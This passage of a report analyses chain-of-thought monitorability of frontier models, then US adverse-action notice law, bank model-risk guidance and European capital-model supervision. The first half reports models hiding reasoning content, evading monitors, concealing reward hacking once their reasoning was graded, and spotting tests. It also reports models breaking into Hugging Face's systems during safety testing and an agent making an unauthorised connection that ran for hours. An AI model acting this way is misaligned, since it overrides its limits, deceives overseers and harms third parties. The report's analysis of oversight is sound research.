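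These numbers were surprising because OpenAI had reported in March 2026 that its models had little control over their reasoning, and that further training after pretraining reduced that control. Six months later, the company had released a model with much more control, so relying on the March result for reassurance about the next model would have been a mistake.

### How much a model can do without writing

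The UK AI Security Institute tests no-CoT capability by having models answer mathematics problems without writing any working. It rates each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. Taylor and colleagues report that Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. None of the models they had tested before could solve problems that would take the student more than about six minutes.

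Both numbers estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the model takes to solve them. They also don't translate directly into a number of steps, because a 40-minute problem may need one clever idea and little calculation, or a lot of calculation that the model has learned to do in parallel. The increase from six to 40 minutes therefore doesn't show that Astra can do nearly seven times as many steps without writing them out.

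The estimate for Astra may also be too high. When the institute first tested the model, for the system card, it warned that the testing had been brief and that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training, which could have let it recall answers instead of working them out.

The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, the length that agents write on long tasks. The result applies only to models that are explicitly told to omit content, and the institute has no figures on how often models do anything similar in ordinary use. In tests designed to measure evasion, both OpenAI and the institute found that recent models can evade some monitors more successfully than earlier ones.

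UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

### Why better pretraining reduces the need to write

Two months after Astra's release, OpenAI published a study of what affects monitorability at each stage of a model's development. The study measured monitorability indirectly, through no-CoT capability and controllability. Better pretraining and some architecture changes raised no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning could raise controllability, and so could training on text written by other models.

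OpenAI measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N$ to the tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

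Better predictors may need to write less because human text often gives answers without showing the working. To reliably predict the last number in "17 × 24 = 408", a model has to do the multiplication before the number appears. Pretraining rewards the correct prediction but gives the model nowhere to write intermediate steps. Lower perplexity therefore comes partly from learning to calculate inside a single pass, where a monitor can't read the calculation.

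The perplexity figures OpenAI published for its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) fit this account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from teaching models to reason in text. Perplexity then fell a long way by GPT-6.2. So the period in which OpenAI's models improved mainly by reasoning in text, which is what monitors read, may have been unusual. This evidence is limited because OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have distorted some comparisons.

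The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) finds a strong correlation between a model's perplexity before further training and what the finished model can do without visible reasoning. The pattern also appears among 25 open models. The post estimates that an internal OpenAI model can do 25-minute tasks (range 15 to 50 minutes) without visible reasoning, and projects hour-long tasks by 2027 if the trend continues.

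The 25-minute estimate is lower than the UK institute's 40 minutes for Astra, which shows how much these figures depend on the problems and method chosen. The direction of the trend is better established than any single estimate.

If the correlation is causal, preserving readable reasoning could require a much larger sacrifice than the monitorability taxes measured so far. Anwar and colleagues' repair lost only about a fifth of the token savings. To limit no-CoT capability, a developer might have to give up improvements in pretraining, which are among the main sources of progress. According to the post, even that wouldn't be enough, because other changes can also raise no-CoT capability.

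### Anthropic's and Google's models

There is less public evidence about Anthropic's and Google's models, and much of it isn't comparable with OpenAI's.

METR, an independent group that tests AI models, compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). It gave agents a side task to complete unnoticed and measured how often a monitor caught them. Letting the monitor read the agents' reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5, but by much less for Claude.

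This result could have occurred even if Claude's reasoning was as informative as GPT-5's. METR had GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's, and a summary may omit the sentence that reveals what the agent is doing. Monitors also caught Claude very often from its actions alone, so seeing its reasoning could improve detection less.

Older Claude models had more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models of the same period. The grading error that Redwood Research described may be one reason. Astra has since caught up. In the UK institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model, considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs. A model that suspects a test may behave better or write differently than it would for a customer, so monitorability scores from such tests may not reflect ordinary use.

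Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, reports that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher for controllability than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet. OpenAI's rise in controllability looks sudden partly because OpenAI measured each generation of its models, while nobody had measured Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was already more controllable.

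Cheng also cites an experiment from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any product, in which the process that rewarded the model had access to its reasoning. The researchers looked for reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the grading to score well without doing the task properly. During training, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words related to it in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

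In a similar run where the reward process had no access to the reasoning, the amount of text about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that grading the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It also shows that a training decision can make a model harder to monitor without any change in architecture or attempt to save tokens.

Outside researchers can't easily fill the gaps in these comparisons. Testing no-CoT capability requires turning the reasoning off, which the public versions of some models don't allow. OpenAI, for example, doesn't offer customers an Astra setting with no reasoning. draganover had to exclude any Claude model that reasoned anyway on more than 10% of the questions. Anthropic has published perplexity scores, but not how they relate to its models' no-CoT capability.

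### Did cost cause the decline?

OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to greater capability. It says it is confident that architectural changes weren't responsible, and that it put no direct pressure on the chain of thought. The critics suspect the company's design and training choices contributed. Both explanations may be partly right.

The evidence from perplexity partly supports OpenAI. Models that predict text better can do more without writing out their reasoning, so a large improvement in pretraining should have reduced monitorability even if OpenAI had changed nothing else. But Astra's no-CoT capability seems too high for this to be the full explanation. draganover fitted a trend line to earlier models, and Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was about 8 standard deviations above the line on another.

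OpenAI's own trend line includes Astra, which makes the model look less unusual because an outlier pulls the line towards itself. But the number of standard deviations depends on how closely the earlier models happened to follow the line, so the figure of 6.6 is less precise than it looks. If Astra saw some of the test problems in training, that could also explain part of the gap.

The loops are an obvious possible explanation for the rest. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes raise no-CoT capability. This is compatible with the company's claim that the changes in Astra were too small to matter much. But the effects of architecture and pretraining are hard to separate. In Schwethelm and colleagues' experiments, looping layers made a model better at predicting text than its number of parameters would suggest. If the same happened in Astra, some of the loops' effect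 would appear in the records as improved perplexity, and OpenAI could count it as greater capability.

Cost is even harder to isolate, because a model that can do more steps internally becomes cheaper and harder to read at the same time. Suppose a task takes $S$ steps in sequence, and the model can do $k$ of them before it has to write down a result. If each result takes $w$ tokens and each token costs $c$, then

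$$\text{results written} = \frac{S}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{cost} = c \times w \times \frac{S}{k}$$

In a hypothetical 60-step task with 50 tokens per result, a model that can do three steps at a time writes 20 results, or 1,000 tokens. At Astra's current price of $40 per million tokens, that costs 4 cents. A model that can do 12 steps at a time writes five results, or 250 tokens, for 1 cent. If every step were equally likely to be written down, a monitor looking for one particular step would find its result in the first model's text a third of the time and in the second model's text a twelfth of the time.

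Increasing $k$ lowers costs and can help a model solve harder problems, so a developer that cared about only one of these goals would still want to increase it. The monitor loses the same text in either case, so one can't infer the developer's motive from a drop in monitorability.

A reward for brevity would be a clearer sign of cost pressure, but OpenAI's account is incomplete. The company advertised that Astra uses tokens efficiently and denied putting any direct pressure on the chain of thought. Both statements can be true if "direct pressure" means grading the content of the reasoning, or if Astra saved tokens by taking fewer turns per task. Under the first reading, OpenAI could still have penalized length, and it would have to say whether it did.

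According to the system card, OpenAI asked Astra to make its reasoning easier to monitor, but this didn't help. If the short chains were only a habit of using few tokens, the request might have been enough to change it. But training can produce habits that resist instructions, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea that a reward for brevity shortened the chains.

OpenAI also appears to have accepted some inconvenience to protect monitoring. Pachocki writes that when the company released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from customers mainly to avoid pressure to tidy up the text, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their models on it. He also expects AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. A company that believed this would have a commercial reason to keep reasoning readable and wouldn't give it up just to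 save on tokens.

On this evidence, cost probably isn't the main cause of Astra's decline. Better pretraining explains a good part of it, and OpenAI would have wanted that improvement whatever tokens cost. But cost does make the decline harder to reverse, because restoring the missing steps to the text would mean paying for tokens Astra no longer needs to answer correctly, an expense competitors could avoid.

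### A monitor that wasn't running

Readable reasoning is useful only if somebody reads it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and data. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they did this on their own initiative during safety testing. OpenAI later said that its monitor for the models' reasoning was not running at the time. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) notes that OpenAI named better monitoring as one of the things that might have prevented the breach.

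Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an analysis for METR, says that the recent incidents in which AI systems broke into other companies left significant evidence in reasoning traces and logs, so there was probably readable text to monitor. A monitor might not have recognised the evidence in time, but neither a length penalty nor a new architecture explains why no monitor was reading the reasoning during the attack.

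There is no evidence that OpenAI left the reasoning unread to save money. A safety test involves far fewer runs than a public service, so reading all of the reasoning would have cost little by comparison. An oversight or a technical decision seems more likely, though the result for Hugging Face was the same whatever the reason.

OpenAI has since described a more elaborate system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It starts with activation probes, small programs that look for warning signs in a model's internal numbers. A model then reviews the agent's work, another agent investigates anything suspicious, and a further automated investigation follows before people respond. The probes don't depend on written reasoning, so they could still work on a model that writes very little.

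Even a working monitor doesn't always stop an agent immediately. In a case Rein cites, an OpenAI agent made an unauthorised connection to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The agent kept running for another two and a half hours before OpenAI shut it down.

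## The American duty to tell rejected borrowers why

AI developers mostly decide how much of a model's reasoning to keep readable and whether anyone reads it. American lenders have had less freedom since the 1970s. A lender that turns down an applicant must give its specific reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them, and they must be the reasons that actually affected the decision. This duty is older than lenders' use of machine learning, and people have argued since its early years about what counts as a reason when a formula makes the decision.

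### Two statutes and a regulation

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the law to more grounds, including race, religion, national origin and age, and required lenders to give rejected applicants reasons. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over responsibility for them in 2011, according to its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

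Section 1002.9 of the regulation covers the letter that lenders call an adverse action notice. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. Besides refusing a loan, adverse action can include closing an account, worsening its terms or refusing to raise a credit limit. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its minimum score or didn't meet its internal policies.

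Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is close to what AI researchers mean by faithfulness. In the loan-officer experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 cited debt to explain its decisions even when a sentence about the applicant's religion had changed the outcome. A lender that sent such an explanation would break both the accuracy rule and the ban on discrimination.

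The reasons must also come from whichever part of the process rejected the applicant. If a scorecard rejected the applicant, the lender has to name factors from the scorecard. If the applicant passed the scorecard but a loan officer refused the loan, the reasons have to come from the officer's review, even if the scorecard used the same facts. If the score was borderline and an officer then refused the loan, the lender has to give reasons from both. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy has to name the bankruptcy.

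The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 separately requires a lender that used a credit score in refusing credit to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. The lender must list up to four factors, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. Rules that took effect in August 2011 extended score disclosure to people who get credit on materially worse terms, according to regalert.today.

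The two duties can require different answers. Suppose a lender refuses a woman with a good credit score because the repayments would take too much of her income. The factors that lowered her score might be a short credit history and two recent card applications. Listing them would accurately explain her score but not why the lender refused her, so under the commentary a list of key factors doesn't satisfy ECOA.

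### What Congress wanted from reasons

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) draws on a 1976 Senate report and two later court decisions to explain the purpose of the duty. Lenders who know they must explain a rejection should be less willing to discriminate. Applicants can correct any wrong information the lender relied on and learn how to improve their credit. According to the Senate report, the duty should also benefit competition among lenders.

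These aims require lenders to give different information. To correct an error, an applicant only needs to know which fact the lender relied on. For example, someone who has never missed a payment will see that "delinquent credit obligations" is wrong. To qualify next time, an applicant needs to know what to change and by how much.

Deterrence is harder because it depends on the lender believing that somebody could catch a false reason. An applicant who has only their own letter usually couldn't. A bank that refused a Black applicant because of race could write "length of employment", and the applicant would need to know how the bank had treated other people with similar jobs to recognize that the reason was false. An examiner or a court can get the bank's records on those people, so deterrence relies on enforcement much more than error correction does.

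### Whether a score can have reasons

A loan officer could say that she refused someone because he had just changed jobs, but a lender using a scorecard refuses applicants because their total points are too low. Anyone who lost points on one factor could have made them up on another, so it isn't obvious that any single factor is the reason. Around 1980, as statistical scoring spread, critics doubted that lenders could get meaningful reasons from it. In 1982 the marketing scholar Noel Capon objected to the scorecards themselves, because their designers used any factor that correlated with default, without a theory of why it would.

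Scoring was also defensible because a scorecard applies the same points to everyone and the lender can calculate exactly what each factor contributed. No loan officer can do that for her own judgment. *Stories, Statistics, and the Regulation of Alternative Data* (Kesari and Verstraete, 2025) quotes the historian Kenneth Lipartito, who argues that scores based on patterns of credit use gave lenders an answer to charges of discrimination.

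The commentary, which the Federal Reserve first adopted in 1985, now allows scoring if lenders name the factors that actually affected the decision. They may name only factors in the scorecard and must include every principal one, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example.

So an accurate reason doesn't have to make sense to the person who gets it. This is unusual in lending. Kesari and Verstraete argue that American oversight of credit has generally relied on intuitive stories about why a factor matters, and that many of these are little more than strong correlations with a plausible explanation attached. The notice rule requires only that the factor counted in the decision, even if no one can explain why it matters.

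### A refusal with two sets of reasons

Even for a simple scorecard, the lender has some choice over which factors to call the principal ones. Take a made-up scorecard with four factors and a cut-off of 150 points:

| Factor | Fewest points | Middle | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | Two or more: 15 | One: 50 | None: 80 |
| Share of card limits in use | Over 70%: 15 | 30–70%: 40 | Under 30%: 60 |
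| Time in current job | Under 1 year: 10 | 1–5 years: 25 | Over 5 years: 40 |
| Time at current address | Under 1 year: 10 | 1–5 years: 20 | Over 5 years: 30 |

An applicant has missed one payment, uses half of his card limits, and has recently changed his job and address. He gets 50 + 40 + 10 + 10 = 110 points, and the lender refuses him.

The commentary describes two ways to find the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The lender can take the average among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the cut-off, or the average among all applicants. If $x_j$ is the applicant's points on factor $j$, $m_j$ is the average just above the cut-off and $a_j$ is the average for everyone, the shortfalls are

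$$m_j - x_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_j - x_j$$

With some plausible averages, they come out like this:

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 50 | 54 | 4 | 76 | 26 |
| Card limits in use | 40 | 42 | 2 | 54 | 14 |
| Time in job | 10 | 34 | 24 | 32 | 22 |
| Time at address | 10 | 21 | 11 | 22 | 12 |
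| Total | 110 | 151 | 41 | 184 | 74 |

Suppose the lender gives two reasons. If it compares the applicant with people just above the cut-off, it will list time in job and time at address, and the notice won't mention the missed payment. If it compares the applicant with all applicants, it will list missed payments as the main reason, followed by time in job.

The applicant's own points have nothing to do with the disagreement, because they cancel when one shortfall is subtracted from the other:

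$$(a_j - x_j) - (m_j - x_j) = a_j - m_j$$

For missed payments, this difference is 22 points. Most applicants have a clean record, but many who barely qualify have missed a payment. Among them, this applicant's record looks ordinary, but his new job sets him apart.

Both answers are accurate and legal. The commentary also allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either of these two, so lenders have considerable discretion when the two give different results.

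Neither notice shows the applicant the quickest way to qualify. If he stayed in his job and home for a year and his missed payment still counted, he would have 50 + 40 + 25 + 20 = 135 points, and the lender would refuse him again. If he also got his card use below 30%, he would have 155 and pass. He can start reducing his card use immediately, but neither method puts it in the top two reasons. Both measure how far he is behind other people, regardless of what he could change, and his shortfall on card use is fairly small.

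### What a lender can leave out

A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so an applicant who reads "age of automobile" may not know whether the car was too old or too new. The lender also doesn't have to show that the factor predicts default, reveal how many points it was worth, or say what would have led to approval.

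The regulation doesn't specify how many reasons a lender must give. The commentary says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, but offers no evidence. Four reasons cover everything in the scorecard above, but may cover only a small part of what influenced a decision in a model with hundreds of variables.

These omissions make the duty inexpensive to comply with, because a lender can keep its formula secret and explain each refusal in a few standard phrases. They also make the notice less useful for educating borrowers than for correcting errors. "Time in job" is enough to alert someone that the lender has the wrong employment record, but it doesn't tell a new employee whether to wait six months or five years.

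### The Bureau's circulars on complex models

In July 2020 the CFPB took a relaxed view of machine learning. regreport.info's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020) quotes a blog post in which the Bureau found "built-in flexibility" in the existing rules. The commentary partly supports this, since it lets lenders choose their own method and doesn't require them to explain how a factor works.

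Two years later, under a different director, the Bureau emphasised the limits of that flexibility. In a 2022 circular, it concluded that lenders can't use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving accurate reasons for a refusal. A lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defence. Lenders may turn to post hoc explanations, but the Bureau warned that these are approximations. Lenders have to be able to check their accuracy, which may not be possible with some models.

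Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for rejection, and a lender can tick the ones that apply. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that ticking the closest reason isn't enough if it isn't the real one. For example, if a model marks someone down because of their profession, the Bureau thought that ticking "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably break the law.

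It took a similar view of lenders that cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops. Giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to specify, for example, the kind of shop or goods. The circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced credit limits based partly on purchases at pawn shops and nightclubs.

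The main point of the 2022 circular follows almost directly from the existing rules. The regulation requires accurate reasons and has no exception for complicated models, so a lender that can't identify its reasons can't comply. The 2023 circular involves more judgment. The rules already forbade lenders from checking the closest reason on a form instead of giving the actual one. In their example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references" instead of "insufficient credit references". But people can reasonably disagree about how much detail about an applicant's shopping is specific enough, and the Bureau hedged its own examples with "likely".

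The circulars weren't law even before the withdrawal. They stated how the Bureau understood the law and intended to enforce it, and the 2023 text says that circulars impose no legal requirements on lenders.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the Bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, gave three reasons. The Bureau wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It was also cutting back enforcement, so it had less need for guidance. And it didn't think anyone had relied on the documents in a way that justified keeping them.

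None of these reasons is a criticism of what the circulars said about algorithms. The notice calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and says the Bureau may reissue some of the documents after a review. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that helps lawyers bring such cases, points out that the statutes, regulations and official commentary did not change (NCLC, 2025). Lawyers can still make the circulars' arguments in court, but without the Bureau's current backing. The law firm Morgan Lewis still listed both circulars as withdrawn in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* on 2 April 2026.

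The Bureau then changed Regulation B itself, which does bind lenders. It received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, adopted it without changes, and published the final rule in April 2026. The rule, which took effect on 21 July, made it harder to show that a lender had illegally discouraged people from applying. It also tightened the conditions for special credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. NCLC says the new conditions practically eliminate such programmes at for-profit lenders.

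The remaining change concerns disparate impact, where a neutral policy disproportionately harms one group and the lender can't justify the policy. Regulation B used to treat this as a possible violation of ECOA, including when the policy was a factor in a scorecard, but the new rule doesn't. The CFPB argues that ECOA lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court has found in other discrimination laws. The earlier rule relied on the 1976 Senate report that explained the duty to give reasons. According to that report, courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

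The rule left the notice requirements alone, but it reduces what an applicant can do with a notice. Suppose a lender names "time at current address", and this factor excludes far more applicants from one ethnic group than from others without predicting default very well. Before July, the notice could have been the start of a disparate-impact claim under ECOA. The lender still has to name the factor, but under the new rule ECOA no longer provides that claim. (A mortgage applicant may still have one under the Fair Housing Act.)

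The change may not last, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community development organisations sued to overturn the amendments on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). NCLC is among the organisations representing the plaintiffs, so it describes the rule as an opponent.

| Text | Binding on lenders? | Position in late 2026 |
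|---|---|---|
| ECOA's duty to give reasons | Yes | Unchanged |
| Regulation B, section 1002.9 | Yes | Unchanged |
| Official commentary on section 1002.9 | The Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation | Unchanged |
| Regulation B on disparate impact, discouragement and special credit programmes | Yes | Amended from 21 July 2026, with a lawsuit pending |
| Circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 | No | Withdrawn on 12 May 2025 |

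### Who enforces the duty

The withdrawal of the circulars probably matters less than the CFPB's cutback in enforcement. In the 2025 notice, the CFPB said it would limit its own enforcement to what the statutes require and wouldn't prioritise cases against companies that ignored the withdrawn guidance. Morgan Lewis reports that the CFPB has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)*, by the law firm Cooley, describes enforcement and supervision in the first half of 2026 as significantly pared down.

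Less supervision particularly weakens the check on false reasons. An applicant who sees only one letter can't tell whether the lender ticked the closest reason on a checklist instead of giving the actual one. An examiner can find out by comparing the reasons in a thousand refusal letters with the factors in the lender's model.

Besides the Bureau, the FTC, the Justice Department, the bank regulators and the states all have some authority over lenders, and applicants can sue. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that California's legislature passed a bill in 2026 to strengthen the state's enforcement of anti-discrimination law in lending and housing. But state enforcement will vary, and private lawsuits usually come from applicants who already suspect that the lender gave them the wrong reason.

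A lender deciding how much to spend on accurate notices therefore has a strict duty but a lower chance of being caught violating it. The law could outlast the current policy, because a later director could restore the circulars as easily as this one withdrew them. A lender that had built a model that produced no usable reasons would then have to replace it or find a way to explain it.

### Whether the notices help applicants

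There is little direct evidence on whether applicants understand the notices or act on them. Some clearly do, since the two appeals court decisions cited in the 2022 circular, from 1983 and 2004, both came from suits by people who had tried to finance a car. But we can't tell from a few lawsuits over several decades what most rejected applicants do, or how many corrected a mistake without suing. Correcting a mistake is probably the most common way for a notice to be useful.

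Deterrence is even harder to measure, since when a lender drops a discriminatory practice to avoid having to explain it, there are no refusals to count. A fall in discrimination after 1976 wouldn't prove that the notices caused it, because the amendments that required the notices also extended the ban on discrimination to race and other grounds.

The rules give some reason to doubt that the notices educate people well. The applicant in the example could follow his notice, stay in his job and home for a year, and still be refused again. A better notice might add the direction of each factor and a realistic way to qualify. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some rejected applicants the usual notice and others the fuller one, then comparing how many understood the notice, disputed an error, or later got credit and repaid it.

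Repayment belongs in that test because telling people what a model rewards can make the model worse. Kesari and Verstraete discuss lenders that use data such as how quickly someone scrolls through a web page. One could argue that fast scrollers are careless about contracts and so more likely to default. But applicants who learned this from a notice could simply scroll more slowly, which would make them no more likely to repay. Someone who pays down a credit card because of a notice, however, has less debt to service. Kesari and Verstraete argue that regulators should find out whether such gaming happens and whether it leaves borrowers with loans they can't repay, rather than rely on how sensible a factor sounds.

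## Bank supervision and European law on complex credit models

A refusal letter explains one decision, while bank supervisors examine the model behind it, including how the bank built it, who tested it and whether its predictions came true. American supervisors used the same guidance from 2011 until April 2026, when they replaced it with a looser version. European supervisors have firmer control over the models banks use to set their capital, and European law gives borrowers a right, enforceable in court, to an explanation.

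### The 2011 American guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. It applied to any method that used statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates, including both scorecards and machine-learning models. The agencies were concerned that a model might be wrong, or that a bank might use a sound model for the wrong purpose, for example by using a scorecard built on borrowers' records to judge people who have never borrowed.

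Their main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model and have enough influence to get it changed. Developers had to state what a model was for, check their data, test the model and document it well enough for an outsider to understand how it worked. Staff with no stake in the outcome then validated it. They reviewed the design and the evidence for each variable, later checked whether customers or markets had changed, and compared the predictions with what happened.

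Suppose a model predicts that 2% of a bank's 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, but 320 default instead of the expected 200. If results keep falling outside the limits the bank set in advance, the bank should adjust or rebuild the model.

This comparison works even on a model that nobody can interpret, which makes it attractive for machine learning. But the bank has to wait a year for the result, and the result doesn't show its cause. The bank also can't learn from it whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, because that person never got the loan. So validators still need to study the model's design.

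The agencies didn't ban opaque models, but they expected banks to scrutinize a model more closely if it was complex, widely used or able to do a lot of damage, and to review every model at least once a year. A bank that couldn't test a model properly was supposed to compensate, for instance by limiting the model's use or making its estimates more cautious.

### What replaced it in 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew this guidance on 17 April 2026. Its successor is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The main ideas survive, including effective challenge, but several of the specific expectations are weaker:

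| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how it changes |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for an outsider to understand the model | "Adequate" |
| Validators | Generally staff with no stake in the result | Rigour counts for more than how the bank organises the work |
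| Use before validation | Not discussed in the cover letter | Acceptable in some urgent cases, with extra controls |

The agencies also wrote that they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, though according to a footnote they can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. Supervisory guidance wasn't law in 2011 either, but an examiner who finds a poorly documented credit model now has to argue that it is unsafe or illegal, and can't just cite the guidance.

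The guidance has no separate section on machine learning, but it covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, which include most of the machine-learning models lenders use for scoring. The agencies treat complexity as one source of risk. They accept that validators may not be able to judge some models by their theory, and suggest "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models as more practical. They don't explain how good an interpretability measure has to be. A bank could therefore validate a complex scoring model with a post hoc explanation method without establishing that the method describes the model correctly.

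On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also said the agencies would soon ask for public comments on how banks use AI.

### A separate text for generative AI

The agencies said they left generative and agentic AI out of the April guidance because these models are new and changing fast. The guidance's twelve pages of advice apply to ordinary statistical scorecards, but a bank that used a language model to assess loan applications, as in the earlier experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, had to rely on its own judgement about controls.

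Supervisors had already begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June, as PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports, citing Reuters. In November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for such questions, announced in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The agency now calls AI in general "super intelligence," following a recent executive order, so the term doesn't imply anything about how capable the models are.

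In its framework, the OCC (2026) lists credit decisions among the uses examiners may look at. It suggests judging risk by what could go wrong and how much the AI is allowed to do unsupervised, not by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach is sensible for payments, but it gives examiners little help with two equally important loan-approval models when one is much harder to explain.

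Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that explainability is one of several factors a bank may consider when it classifies a use of AI, along with reversibility and effects on customers. It also notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. Their existing legal duties still apply, so a bank that lets a language model refuse loans must give accurate reasons.

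### Models that set a bank's capital

European supervisors have a stronger position because a large bank needs their permission to use its own models to work out how much capital its loans need. Capital is the shareholders' money that banks must use to fund part of their lending, so that losses don't fall on depositors. In the opening of its guide to such models, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) explains that EU law allows banks to use them for this purpose only with the ECB's permission, and that the guide describes how the ECB applies the law when a bank asks.

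A calculation for home loans shows why it doesn't take the bank's word for the result. Leaving aside buffers and minimum floors, the capital a bank needs for each euro it lends is

$$K = \mathrm{LGD} \times \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{PD}) + \sqrt{R}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right) - \mathrm{PD}\right]$$

PD is the estimated probability that a borrower defaults within a year, and LGD is the share of the loan the bank would then lose. $R$ describes how much borrowers tend to get into trouble at the same time, and EU law sets it at 0.15 for home loans. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The outer $\Phi$ term estimates the default rate in a year so bad that it occurs only once in a thousand years.

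If a bank has €10 billion of home loans with an LGD of 20% and its model estimates PD at 1%, the default rate in the terrible year is about 11% and the bank needs about €200 million of capital. If the model estimates PD at 0.5%, the default rate is about 6.7% and the bank needs about €125 million. A model that wrongly halves its estimate of PD therefore reduces the bank's required capital by about €75 million, and the mistake may go unnoticed until a recession.

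The ECB first set out its expectations for machine learning in these models in July 2025. The ECB (2025) said that such models must be adequately explainable and that their performance must justify their complexity. The current version of the ECB's guide, 4.1, dates from June 2026 and keeps these expectations, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026).

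iason's *Argo Collection* (2025), a consultancy's review of the guide, describes in detail what a bank must do. It has to give an economic rationale for the model's structure and inputs, and show that any added complexity brings enough improvement in performance. If the old model separates good borrowers from bad ones almost as well, this will be hard to show. The bank also has to record every setting needed to rebuild the model, down to the random seeds and, where it matters, the order of the training data.

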